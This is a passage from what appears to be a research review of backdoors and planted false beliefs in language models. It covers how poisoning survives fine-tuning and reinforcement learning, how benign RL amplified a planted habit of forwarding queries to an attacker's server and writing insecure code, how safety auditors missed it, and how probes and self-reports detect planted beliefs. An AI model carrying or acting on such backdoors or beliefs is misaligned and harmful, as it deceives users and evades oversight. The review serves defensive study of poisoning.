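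If this is right, the backdoor is close to a planted belief that the model acts on. It would also mean that removing suspicious conversations from the training data is not enough, because plain prose did more harm. But the tests counted only commands, so they do not show whether the models would state the rule if asked, or apply it to actions other than the one in the documents.

The demonstrations may also have failed for simpler reasons. Their success rate was close to zero after pretraining and no more than 3.3% immediately after fine-tuning, so the later stages had little to erase. The demonstrations used 32 conversation formats, none of which matched the finished agent's, and the models may have tied the behaviour to those formats. With planted preferences, by contrast, Graf and colleagues found that conversations had a more lasting effect than the same content without speaker labels.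 However, their unlabelled text was still an exchange of remarks and did not state a general rule.

### Why reinforcement learning can leave a backdoor in place

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. They studied a developer who turns someone else's model into a programming agent without knowing it has a backdoor. Before the developer's training, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs, each sampled once. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on clean programming tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

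When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's rate from 6% to 12%. The difference was six test cases, and the researchers say they do not know whether it would recur. *Sleeper Agents* reports that, in one configuration, the model also inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a side effect of better coding. There is firmer evidence that a backdoor mostly removed by fine-tuning did not keep shrinking during reinforcement learning.

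Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide a possible reason in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on unrelated tests, while fine-tuning achieved similar gains at the cost of older abilities. The researchers could predict the loss fairly well from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the task's prompts x:

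E[Σ π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x))]

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y|x) is the same probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The value is zero if training has not changed these probabilities. Reinforcement learning tends to keep it small because it trains on the model's own answers, making some more likely and others less so. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere, which may be far from anything it would have written.

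For a backdoor, this suggests two forms of protection. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never performs the planted behaviour there, and a low reward cannot discourage it. And if training changes the model only slightly overall, it is less likely to erase the behaviour by accident. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test backdoors, though, and other work disputes their account of forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares ways of training one model to match another's output. There, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected forgetting more than whether the model trained on its own text. At equal learning rates, models that trained on text from elsewhere actually forgot slightly less. (A later section covers backdoors that pass from one model to another through such training.)

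### When the reward favours the planted habit

In November 2026, Lai, Carlini and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They used two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Poisoned fine-tuning examples taught the models to forward the user's question to an outside server and use its reply. The researchers controlled the server and made sure it returned correct answers. They planted the behavior so weakly that the models showed it in only 0 to 0.2% of responses.

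They then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean exam-style questions, rewarding correct answers. The habit rose to between 40 and 98% of responses on the training questions, depending on the model and the run. On questions from two tests not used in training, it reached 13 to 30%. In Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300.

The training algorithm, which is now common, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. Suppose one of four attempts consults the server and is correct, while the other three are wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Because the correct attempt scored above the average, training reinforces everything in it, including the call to the server.

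A simplified calculation shows when this leads to growth. Let p be the probability that the model shows the habit on a training question. Let a be its chance of a correct answer when it does and b its chance when it does not. The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so an attempt with the habit beats the average by (1 − p)(a − b). Such attempts occur in proportion to p, which makes the total push towards the habit proportional to

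p(1 − p)(a − b).

If the habit helps, a is greater than b and the push is positive. The push is tiny while p is small, strongest when p is one half, and weak again once almost every attempt shows the habit. This matches the long flat start and sudden rise in Qwen3-8B. If the habit doesn't affect the reward, or never appears on the training questions, the push is zero. If the habit leads to wrong answers, the push is negative and training suppresses the habit.

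Lai and colleagues present similar evidence from the training run itself. Responses that called the server began to receive noticeably higher rewards than the others around step 80, well before the habit became common. This does not quite fit with the reported rate of calls, which is exactly zero until step 144, because the comparison needs at least a few calls. The reported rate may have missed them. A more weakly planted version of the habit did not grow in 600 steps, as one would expect if the model almost never tried it.

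These conditions probably explain why Hu and colleagues saw no such growth. Their reinforcement learning used clean tasks on which the poisoned models almost never ran the planted command, so p was close to zero. Running the command would not have solved the tasks either, so it would have earned no extra reward. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the habit occasionally appeared on the training questions and usually produced the correct answer. Neither team compared the two designs, so this explanation is an inference.

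Lai and colleagues also tested a version triggered by a phrase that was common in the reinforcement-learning questions. On inputs with the phrase, the habit rose from almost nothing to about 30% in Qwen3-8B and 73% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Without the phrase, it stayed at zero in Qwen3-8B and around 7% in Claude Haiku 4.5. If the phrase had never appeared in the training questions, the habit would have stayed dormant, because the model would have had no chance to earn a reward with it.

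The attack also requires that the model have network access during training, that the server stay reachable throughout, and that the server's answers be better than the model's own. The researchers could easily meet the last condition because the questions came from public datasets with known answers. They planted the habit in fine-tuning and argue that one planted in pretraining would grow the same way if it started out equally strong. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

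The same reasoning applies to a false belief. If the answer key is correct, the model loses reward only on questions where the belief leads it to a wrong answer. If the key contains the same error, the model earns reward for the false answer. This happened in the loop that Chauhan and colleagues studied, where the model's own programs supplied the key.

### Opinions attached to correct answers

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted opinion that earns no reward itself. In another experiment, Lai and colleagues had the server add a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer to its correct answers and ask the model to copy it. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its responses, and training reinforced the whole response. On 103 separate questions about which printer to buy, the share of answers mentioning that brand rose from 7% to 68%, while the share for the brand the model originally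 preferred fell from 64% to 21%.

The effect extended beyond brands to insecure code. When the server attached examples of such code, the share of insecure programs rose from 6 to 72% in the most heavily poisoned version of Qwen3-8B. This figure includes only responses in which the model did not contact the server, so the model itself had learned to write the flawed code. The rate stayed at 2% in a model without the planted habit.

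Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation and described it as an attempt to make the model advertise a product. Its safety training blocked the planted opinion but not the habit of sending questions to the server. A request to copy an advertisement is easy to recognise, and the researchers expect that subtler biases might avoid being blocked.

### Whether developers would notice

In one run of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of responses that called the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the improvement came from the server, but a developer who saw only standard measures of progress, such as accuracy, would think the run had gone unusually well.

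Lai and colleagues tried two automatic checks on about 1% of the training transcripts. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that detects harmful content such as toxic language, flagged 13 of 409 responses. Unsurprisingly, none of the 13 had called the server. The researchers then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. With the best version, 1 of 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%.

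With so few flags, the true precision could be several times higher or lower. Precision also depends on how many bad responses are in the sample, and it does not measure the share that the auditor missed. Still, the result is poor given that the final instructions listed unauthorised requests to outside servers as suspicious. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. A log of network connections would also record them, and blocking outside access would prevent this attack. None of these measures would help against a planted habit that earns its reward without contacting an outside server.

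### Training models to name their own triggers

Another approach is to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did in *From Poisoned to Aware*. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they planted five kinds of backdoor, including versions of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor and the gibberish attack by Zhang and colleagues. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for an exact match.

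Simply asking the models for the trigger did not work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour often cannot work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. The researchers first tried to fix this by reversing the fine-tuning examples, so that the model learned to produce the question from the answer. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the best guess scored no higher than 0.042 on average.

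They then added reinforcement learning. The model saw a request without the trigger, such as a harmful one that it would normally refuse, and proposed a trigger. The researchers added the proposal to ten requests and checked how often a frozen copy of the poisoned model misbehaved. Writing S for that success rate and L for a score between 0 and 1 that favours short proposals, the reward was

R = (S + S × L) / 2.

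A short proposal that had no effect therefore received no reward. Because useful guesses were rare at first, the researchers stored the best ones and reused them in later training steps.

After this training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on average, depending on the backdoor. The improvement was sudden in four of the five cases, and in one of them it happened within about 20 steps. Shen and colleagues then retrained the poisoned models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present. This reduced the attack success rate by about 73 percentage points on average, to at most 5.1% in every case, but some models became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

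To use the method, the defender must already know what the bad behaviour looks like, because the reward depends on recognising it. The defender also needs the poisoned training data for the reversed examples, and reinforcement learning failed without those examples. At least 10% of the training data were poisoned, a far higher share than in any of the pretraining experiments. Someone who has the data and knows what to look for might find the trigger by searching the data directly. All five backdoors were planted in fine-tuning, and the researchers did not test the method on one planted in pretraining.

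It is also debatable whether the models became aware of their backdoors, as the title suggests. The training let them try guesses and rewarded the ones that worked, which is a form of search. The model with the code backdoor often proposed phrases that nobody had planted but that still produced vulnerable code. These phrases help find dangerous inputs, but they are weak evidence that the model was already aware of its backdoor. The method has no direct equivalent for a planted belief, which has no trigger to find. Rewarding the model for naming its false beliefs would require already knowing which ones are false.

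*Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), presents a method that does not require knowing the behaviour in advance. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, that makes these versions describe their own behaviour. The adapter can sometimes make a new version describe its behaviour correctly as well. AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to hide a troubling behaviour. With ten guesses per model, an automated investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

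The adapter also reports many behaviours that the model does not have. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven hidden behaviours, and its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described a wrong behaviour. The paper's own method detected all seven, but it needs the data that taught the model the behaviour.

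In the test most relevant to text planted in pretraining, Shenoy and colleagues put the hidden behaviour into the original model before training the adapter. The adapter then described the behaviour in only 8 to 10% of responses, compared with 22 to 26% when they added it afterwards. Real pretraining poisoning would probably be even harder for the adapter to describe, because the researchers planted this behaviour by fine-tuning.

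## Whether a model can find a planted belief by examining itself

Introspection adapters and similar tools need extra training. A developer could more simply ask the model to doubt its answer, look for errors in a text or say how sure it is. Whether such a check works depends largely on how much the planted text has also changed the model's related answers.

### Planting a belief with synthetic documents

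Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply a model can believe a false claim. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, further trains a finished model on generated documents, all written as if the claim were true. Safety researchers use it to make a model believe it is in a situation they cannot stage, such as one where nobody is testing it.

For each claim, the researchers prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including evidence and consequences. A language model expanded the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta chat model, on the combined set. Half of the documents therefore supported a single false claim, compared with about 1% or less of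 the data in the pretraining experiments. For this reason, the study shows how a deeply planted belief behaves rather than how easily an attacker could create one.

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025, so nothing the model had learned contradicted them. Others changed the outcome of earlier events, such as a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The claims the researchers call egregious contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it actually follows an inverse square law.

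Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that require fewer resources. Prompting puts the claim in the instructions given to a model before a conversation. The team tried 20 persuasive versions, written by Anthropic's Claude, and kept the most effective. Weight editing directly changes selected parameters to link a subject to a new answer, such as linking cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F. The team used AlphaEdit for this, making a separate edit for each part of the description.

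### Using the claim without being asked about it

The researchers define belief depth as the degree to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They look at whether the model uses the claim in indirect reasoning, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

To test indirect reasoning about cakes, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial kitchens and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, skipping unclear answers. Both prompting and synthetic documents made the model use most of the claims in such tasks. Weight editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

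One planted claim was an invented theory that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience courses, the model trained on documents and the prompted model both recommended them, citing the theory and the fictitious researchers behind it. The edited model weighed both options without mentioning the theory.

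The variety of the documents mattered most for whether the model used the claim in indirect tasks. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, the model used the claim much less in these tasks, though its answers to direct questions hardly changed. Two models can therefore give the same false answer to a direct question and differ greatly in how much the false claim affects their other answers. The realism of the documents mattered little. Asserting the claim plainly and consistently helped, as it did with the stated rules in the agent backdoors planted by Hu and colleagues.

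### Telling the model that it has learned something false

Slocum and colleagues tested self-examination most directly by warning models "You were just finetuned on something false" and telling them to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning lowered belief only slightly in models trained on synthetic documents, but substantially in models given the false belief through a prompt.

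The models differed, for example, on a Kansas vote over an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The planted claim was that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% of voters had rejected it. After the warning, the model trained on documents still answered that it had passed, attributing this to "verified information". The prompted model and the edited model both gave the true outcome.

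The researchers also showed the model a passage containing the planted claim, said that another model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The model trained on the Kansas claim raised a confused objection about whether the courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated the planted claim that the amendment had passed. A developer who counted how often the model found fault with a text would have wrongly concluded that the check worked.

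In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions and tried to talk the first out of the claim. Models trained on documents usually held firm and often tried to convert their opponent, while prompted models often gave in. But the opponent's arguments were sometimes weak. In the published Kansas debate, it mostly argued that such a narrow margin could not have had such swift legal effects, which is not true of referendums in general.

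More thinking time did not help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model trained to reason before it answers. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. None of these methods consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. In one case it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and usually towards the falsehood on plausible ones.

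The researchers suspect that current reasoning training does not reward a model for questioning its firm beliefs. If so, future training could change this. Increasing model size alone is unlikely to help, since among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the planted claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

These tests all named the subject of the false claim. It is harder for a model to find the claim without being told the subject. Slocum and colleagues asked models what false information they had recently been trained on. After a basic version of the method, some models named the right subject, but they named it about as often when asked for something *true* they had recently learned. The subject came up easily because the training had concentrated on it, and the models showed no sign of recognising the claim as false. Adding web pages to the training data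 and starting each synthetic document with a special marker almost removed the effect.

Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better and often revealed the planted claim. This probably depended on the documents describing their claims as surprising or unexpected far more often than ordinary web pages do. An attacker who wrote in a more matter-of-fact style would probably not leave this clue.

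### Looking for signs in the model's internal activity

A model could give a false answer while its internal activity still marks the answer as false. Researchers check for this with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it processes a statement. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They counted a planted claim as believed if the probe labelled the claim true and the real fact false. Most planted claims passed this test, but the blatantly false ones did not.

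Claims planted by prompting also passed the probe, although prompted models dropped them under pressure. The probe may therefore reflect what a model treats as true in the current conversation, so passing it may be weaker evidence than it first appears.

The researchers then tried a stricter test on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate true from false across these 40 subjects and 20 untouched ones, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. These are also the kinds of claim that would be easiest for an attacker to plant.

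In principle, a developer could plant some known falsehoods, train a probe on them and use it to search for others. But the probe in this experiment seems to have relied partly on the same tone of surprise in the synthetic documents, so it might miss falsehoods from another source.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different readout, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it makes more likely in the output. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while the model processed a false claim. These words were common in the original model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In models trained on synthetic documents about a single false claim, they remained common for other false claims but not for the planted one.

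A model can thus judge facts reasonably well in general but fail to recognize falsehoods on one subject. Testing it on a broad set of known falsehoods would give little warning of this. The lens also counts only a short list of words, so it might miss doubt that a model represents in some other way.

### Where planted beliefs broke down

Synthetic document fine-tuning failed most clearly on egregious claims. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the true and false descriptions side by side, the models usually chose the true one for egregious claims. Self-examination worked in these cases because the models retained enough of what they knew about the subject. Asking in several ways may therefore catch absurd claims that a single question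 misses.

The original model's relative probability for the false answer, measured before fine-tuning, was a good predictor of success and explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A developer who suspects that someone has tampered with a finished model could compare it with the earlier version, but there is no earlier version if the false text was in the pretraining data.

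Outside evidence weakened planted beliefs much more than argument did. In one test, the model appeared to search the web and find a page giving the true account, and its belief in the planted claim fell substantially. But a page giving the false account had a comparable effect on a model without the planted belief. Both models' beliefs shifted toward what the page said, so outside evidence helps only when the source is right.

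### Documents that admit to being false

A clear warning in the training text does not reliably stop a model from learning a false claim. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document stating that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When asked, the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy, so either they did not judge the text this way during training or they learned the claims in spite of it.

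The researchers did prevent the belief from forming when they replaced the documents with conversations. Each conversation began with an instruction to pretend that the false description was true. When tested without the instruction, the model no longer stated the claim. The researchers suggest that it had learned to play a role when told to, without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction before a document, outside a conversation, did not fully prevent the belief.

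The researchers also asked models how realistic 40 of the synthetic documents looked. The original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects as clearly artificial. Models trained on documents about a subject gave higher ratings to documents on that subject, and for the most plausible claims rated them as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This is a bad sign for self-filtering, because a model with a planted belief may favour the kind of text that planted it. However, the models rated realism rather than quality, and nobody used the ratings to choose training data.

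### Whether low confidence gives the belief away

A model might be less sure of a planted claim than of real knowledge, since it has seen text supporting both sides. *Layer of Truth* tested a similar idea by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. The researchers varied the share of the text that stated the false version, such as that tigers run faster than cheetahs.

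The middle column of the table gives the share of answers that stated the falsehood, across model sizes. The last column shows how far ahead the true answer was in the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, as an average difference in log odds. A negative number means the false answer was ahead.

| False share of the text | False answers | Lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | about +3 to +4 |
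| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The false answers mostly replaced correct ones. The share of answers that the researchers classed as ambiguous, because they matched neither the true nor the false version, stayed at roughly 25 to 35% throughout. The models therefore did not become more evasive, but this share does not measure how confident they were.

The last column comes closer to measuring confidence. A lead of 7.3 means odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. In the model trained on 10% false text, the odds in favour of the true answer were only between about 20 to 1 and 55 to 1. A filter that kept only high-confidence answers would therefore be more likely to keep the first model's false answers than the second model's true ones. With an even mix of true and false text, the odds were about 4.5 to 1, so repeated sampling might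 reveal some disagreement, though these figures are averages and the odds varied widely between questions.

Asking models for reasons did not reliably expose the falsehood. Early in training, they justified false answers fluently. For example, they said helium's atomic number is four because it has four protons, when it actually has two. After about 1,000 training steps, the false answers remained, but the justifications broke down into repetition and fragments. A developer would notice the breakdown, but it may be a side effect of training so long on such narrow text.

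Asking in another language gave mixed results. When the *Layer of Truth* team asked the same questions in Russian, the models again gave fewer correct answers, but their wrong answers were more often ambiguous and less often the planted answer. Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean and found no drop in belief, although all the synthetic documents were in English. Their documents were more varied and their model was larger, and either difference may have helped the belief carry over to other languages.

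*Layer of Truth* reports that copying internal activity from a clean model into the poisoned one restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. The repair worked less well the more strongly the model preferred the falsehood. It also requires a clean copy of the model, which someone relying on self-examination would not have.

### Stating a claim while still representing the truth

How a developer or an attacker presents a claim can determine whether a model believes it or merely repeats it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 facts from recent news that their model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, was confident about. For each fact, they had the model write two sets of training answers that stated the same false outcome. For the first set, they instructed the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they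 described a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the outcome was true. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the answers.

All the fine-tuned models stated the false outcome. To see what else they represented, the researchers scored statements with a truth probe and calculated

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s,

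where s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. A value above zero means that the model still represents the truth as more true than the claim it now states. After training on the story version, the value was below zero for most facts, so the falsehood had overtaken the truth. The instructed version left more of the original belief intact.

The instructed version also made models behave worse on questions unrelated to the fact, for example by giving harmful or deceptive answers. Models that still represented the truth more strongly gave such answers more often, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The story version caused less of this behavior for 11 of the 12 facts.

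Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned because it states what it represents as false. Their data fit this explanation, but twelve facts and a correlation cannot establish the cause. The two kinds of training answers also differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Training on mildly wrong answers led to bad behaviour on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the most absurd answers led to it on over 60%. The model wrote wrong solutions to new problems, but it still preferred the right answer when choosing between a right and a wrong one. A model could detect this kind of falsehood by comparing its written answers with its multiple-choice answers, which would conflict.

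Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Slocum and colleagues, whose models did not state the claim after training with an instruction to pretend. The results probably differ because Slocum and colleagues kept the instruction in the training data and removed it only for the test, so their models could learn to repeat the falsehood only when told to. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed the instruction before training, so their model had no such cue to associate with the falsehood.

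Neither version would have been easy to screen out beforehand. The safety filter Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set of false answers, and a GPT-4o judge that checked for harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both tools flagged 76 to 99% of the examples in sets of openly dangerous medical and financial advice. The tools check for harm, and a false news item contains none that a reader could see.

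Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had more success with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Before any fine-tuning, both versions of the false answers scored higher on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matching true answers. But the two versions scored about the same, so the scores did not predict which one would do more damage. The researchers also compared each set with a true version of the same text, which developers could write only if they already knew the truth.

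A false claim embedded in a coherent story is therefore the hardest to find. The model is more likely to accept it, and it causes less internal conflict and less bad behaviour that could reveal it. The next section explains why training removes scattered errors more easily than coherent ones. The researchers trained only on questions and answers, so it is unknown whether synthetic documents have the same effect.

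### When the direct answer is correct but the decision is not

The opposite mismatch also occurs, in which a model answers the direct question correctly but acts as if it did not know the answer. Tian and Rizoiu looked for this in the guessing game described earlier, in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each of eight cities has a code of seven binary digits, one per question, and a fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to the model's answers.

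Any two codes differ in exactly four positions. The false capital beats the true one only if the model favours it on at least three of the four questions where their codes differ, or on two with a favourable tie-break. This helps explain why most of the poisoned models usually still picked the true capital.

Surprisingly, poisoning also affected facts that seemed unharmed. After 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which poisoning changed the choice from the true capital to the false one. In a model three times as large, they accounted for 12 of 18. Two clean models trained on the same text disagreed in this way in only about three rounds at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

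Poisoning also caused mistakes that did not look like the planted claim. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, picked the true capital 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones. The false capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 points lost, so someone looking for the planted error would miss most of the added mistakes. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the closest code may belong to a third city.

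False statements had far less influence in the game than on direct questions, whereas the models that Slocum and colleagues trained widely used the claims planted in them. The training text may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements built from a few templates, and Slocum and colleagues found that training on text with little variety limits how much a model uses a claim indirectly but does not change its direct answers.

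### Which part of a false story a model learns

The models trained on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires often repeated the false story of arson arrests without the false number, 183. To separate the story from the number, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired a true or false description with a true or false number, and trained new models on each of the four combinations.

The false description misled models even when the number was true. Models trained on passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" repeated the claim in 7 of 12 answers when the passages gave the true number, 24, and in 8 of 12 when they gave a false one, 183. One model trained on the true number wrote that 24 people had been "arrested for arson". No model trained on the accurate wording made this claim, even when the number was false.

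Models could give the false number less often while it still affected their decisions. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the original posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure is below 50. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the models gave other large numbers instead.

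The posts did not cause all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text got 68 of the 96 checks wrong, often because they guessed 133, so the fair comparison is between 86 errors and 68. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong. No model gave the true number at the end of training, including those trained on the corrections.

### What retraining on the truth restored

The simplest repair, further training on clean text that avoids the subject, can strengthen a planted belief. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a poisoned model further on text that did not mention the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The cause is unclear, but the result means that more clean data is not a safe remedy by itself.

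Training on the true facts restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions. After this training, models whose original training had replaced the true capitals with false ones favored the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game, they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Clean models that received the same correction chose correctly 88.4% of the time.

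In 696 of 825 rounds, the model answered all five direct wordings correctly but still picked the wrong city. It picked the planted city in only 25 rounds, so the old belief had not resurfaced. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost random. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Accuracy was poor even on questions that put the true and the false capital in the same group, where the belief could not affect the answer. Correction had made the model answer a familiar question correctly, but its ability to use the knowledge in other ways had broken down.

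When the original training had added false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7% after correction. Correction damaged the decisions of Llama and Gemma models even when they had not been poisoned, so retraining on short factual statements can do harm by itself. The near-random result comes from three runs of a single model.

Still, it shows that after such a repair a developer should check the direct answer, tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it, and questions on the same subject that have the same answer whether the true or the false version is correct.

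## Why training removes scattered errors more easily than coherent ones

Web pages often contradict one another, yet language models usually answer common questions correctly, possibly because wrong answers vary from page to page while the right answer stays the same. A planted claim repeated in the same form on hundreds of pages would not vary in this way. Krestnikov (2026) tested the idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. The experiment is based on reasoning from data compression.

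### Prediction as compression

A compression program gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. With the best possible code, a text to which a model assigns probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so a text with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a text with probability 1/32 takes five. Pretraining minimises this quantity, summed over all tokens. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, therefore describe ordinary language-model training as training for maximum compression. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that any next-token predictor yields a compressor that wastes at most two bits per text beyond the predictor's own error. The reverse also holds if the compressor's codes keep the texts in alphabetical order.

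A complete description must include the model as well, because nobody can decode the text without it. The minimum description length principle, a standard idea in statistics, favours the model M that gives the data D the lowest total

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. A rule belongs in the model only if it saves more bits than it costs. As Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a complicated rule therefore pays off only when there is enough data.

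Language-model training minimises only the second term. Counting the parameters at their full stored size would not help, since they usually take up far more space than they save. Delétang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but with the model included the result was 14 times as large as the original. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes prequential coding, which avoids this problem. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on each batch of data after sending it, so the parameters never need to be sent. Early batches take more bits to send because the networks still predict them badly, and these extra bits reflect how much the networks had to learn.

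### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a collection contains 2,000 mathematics problems, half with the right answer and half with a wrong one, in random order. Each problem has 16 equally plausible wrong answers, and describing a rule for working out answers takes 200 bits. The table compares random wrong answers with wrong answers that all follow a single false rule.

| Bits needed for | Random wrong answers | One false rule |
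|---|---|---|
| The rules | 200 | 400 |
| Saying whether each answer is right or wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Saying which wrong answer it is | 4,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,200 | 2,400 |

Picking one of 16 possibilities takes four bits, so 1,000 random errors take 4,000 bits. The false rule takes 200 bits however many wrong answers it produces, which is fewer than random errors take once there are more than 50 of them.

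The best predictor gives each answer a probability equal to how often it appears, whether or not it is true. The right answer therefore gets one half in both collections. When the errors are random, each wrong answer gets only 1/32, so the right answer is by far the most likely. If they all follow one false rule, the false answer also gets one half and ties with the right one. If a real network gives the right answer a probability above one half, the cause must lie in how networks learn. For example, they may find a rule sooner than they memorise a list of exceptions.

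### Right answers against random and coherent errors

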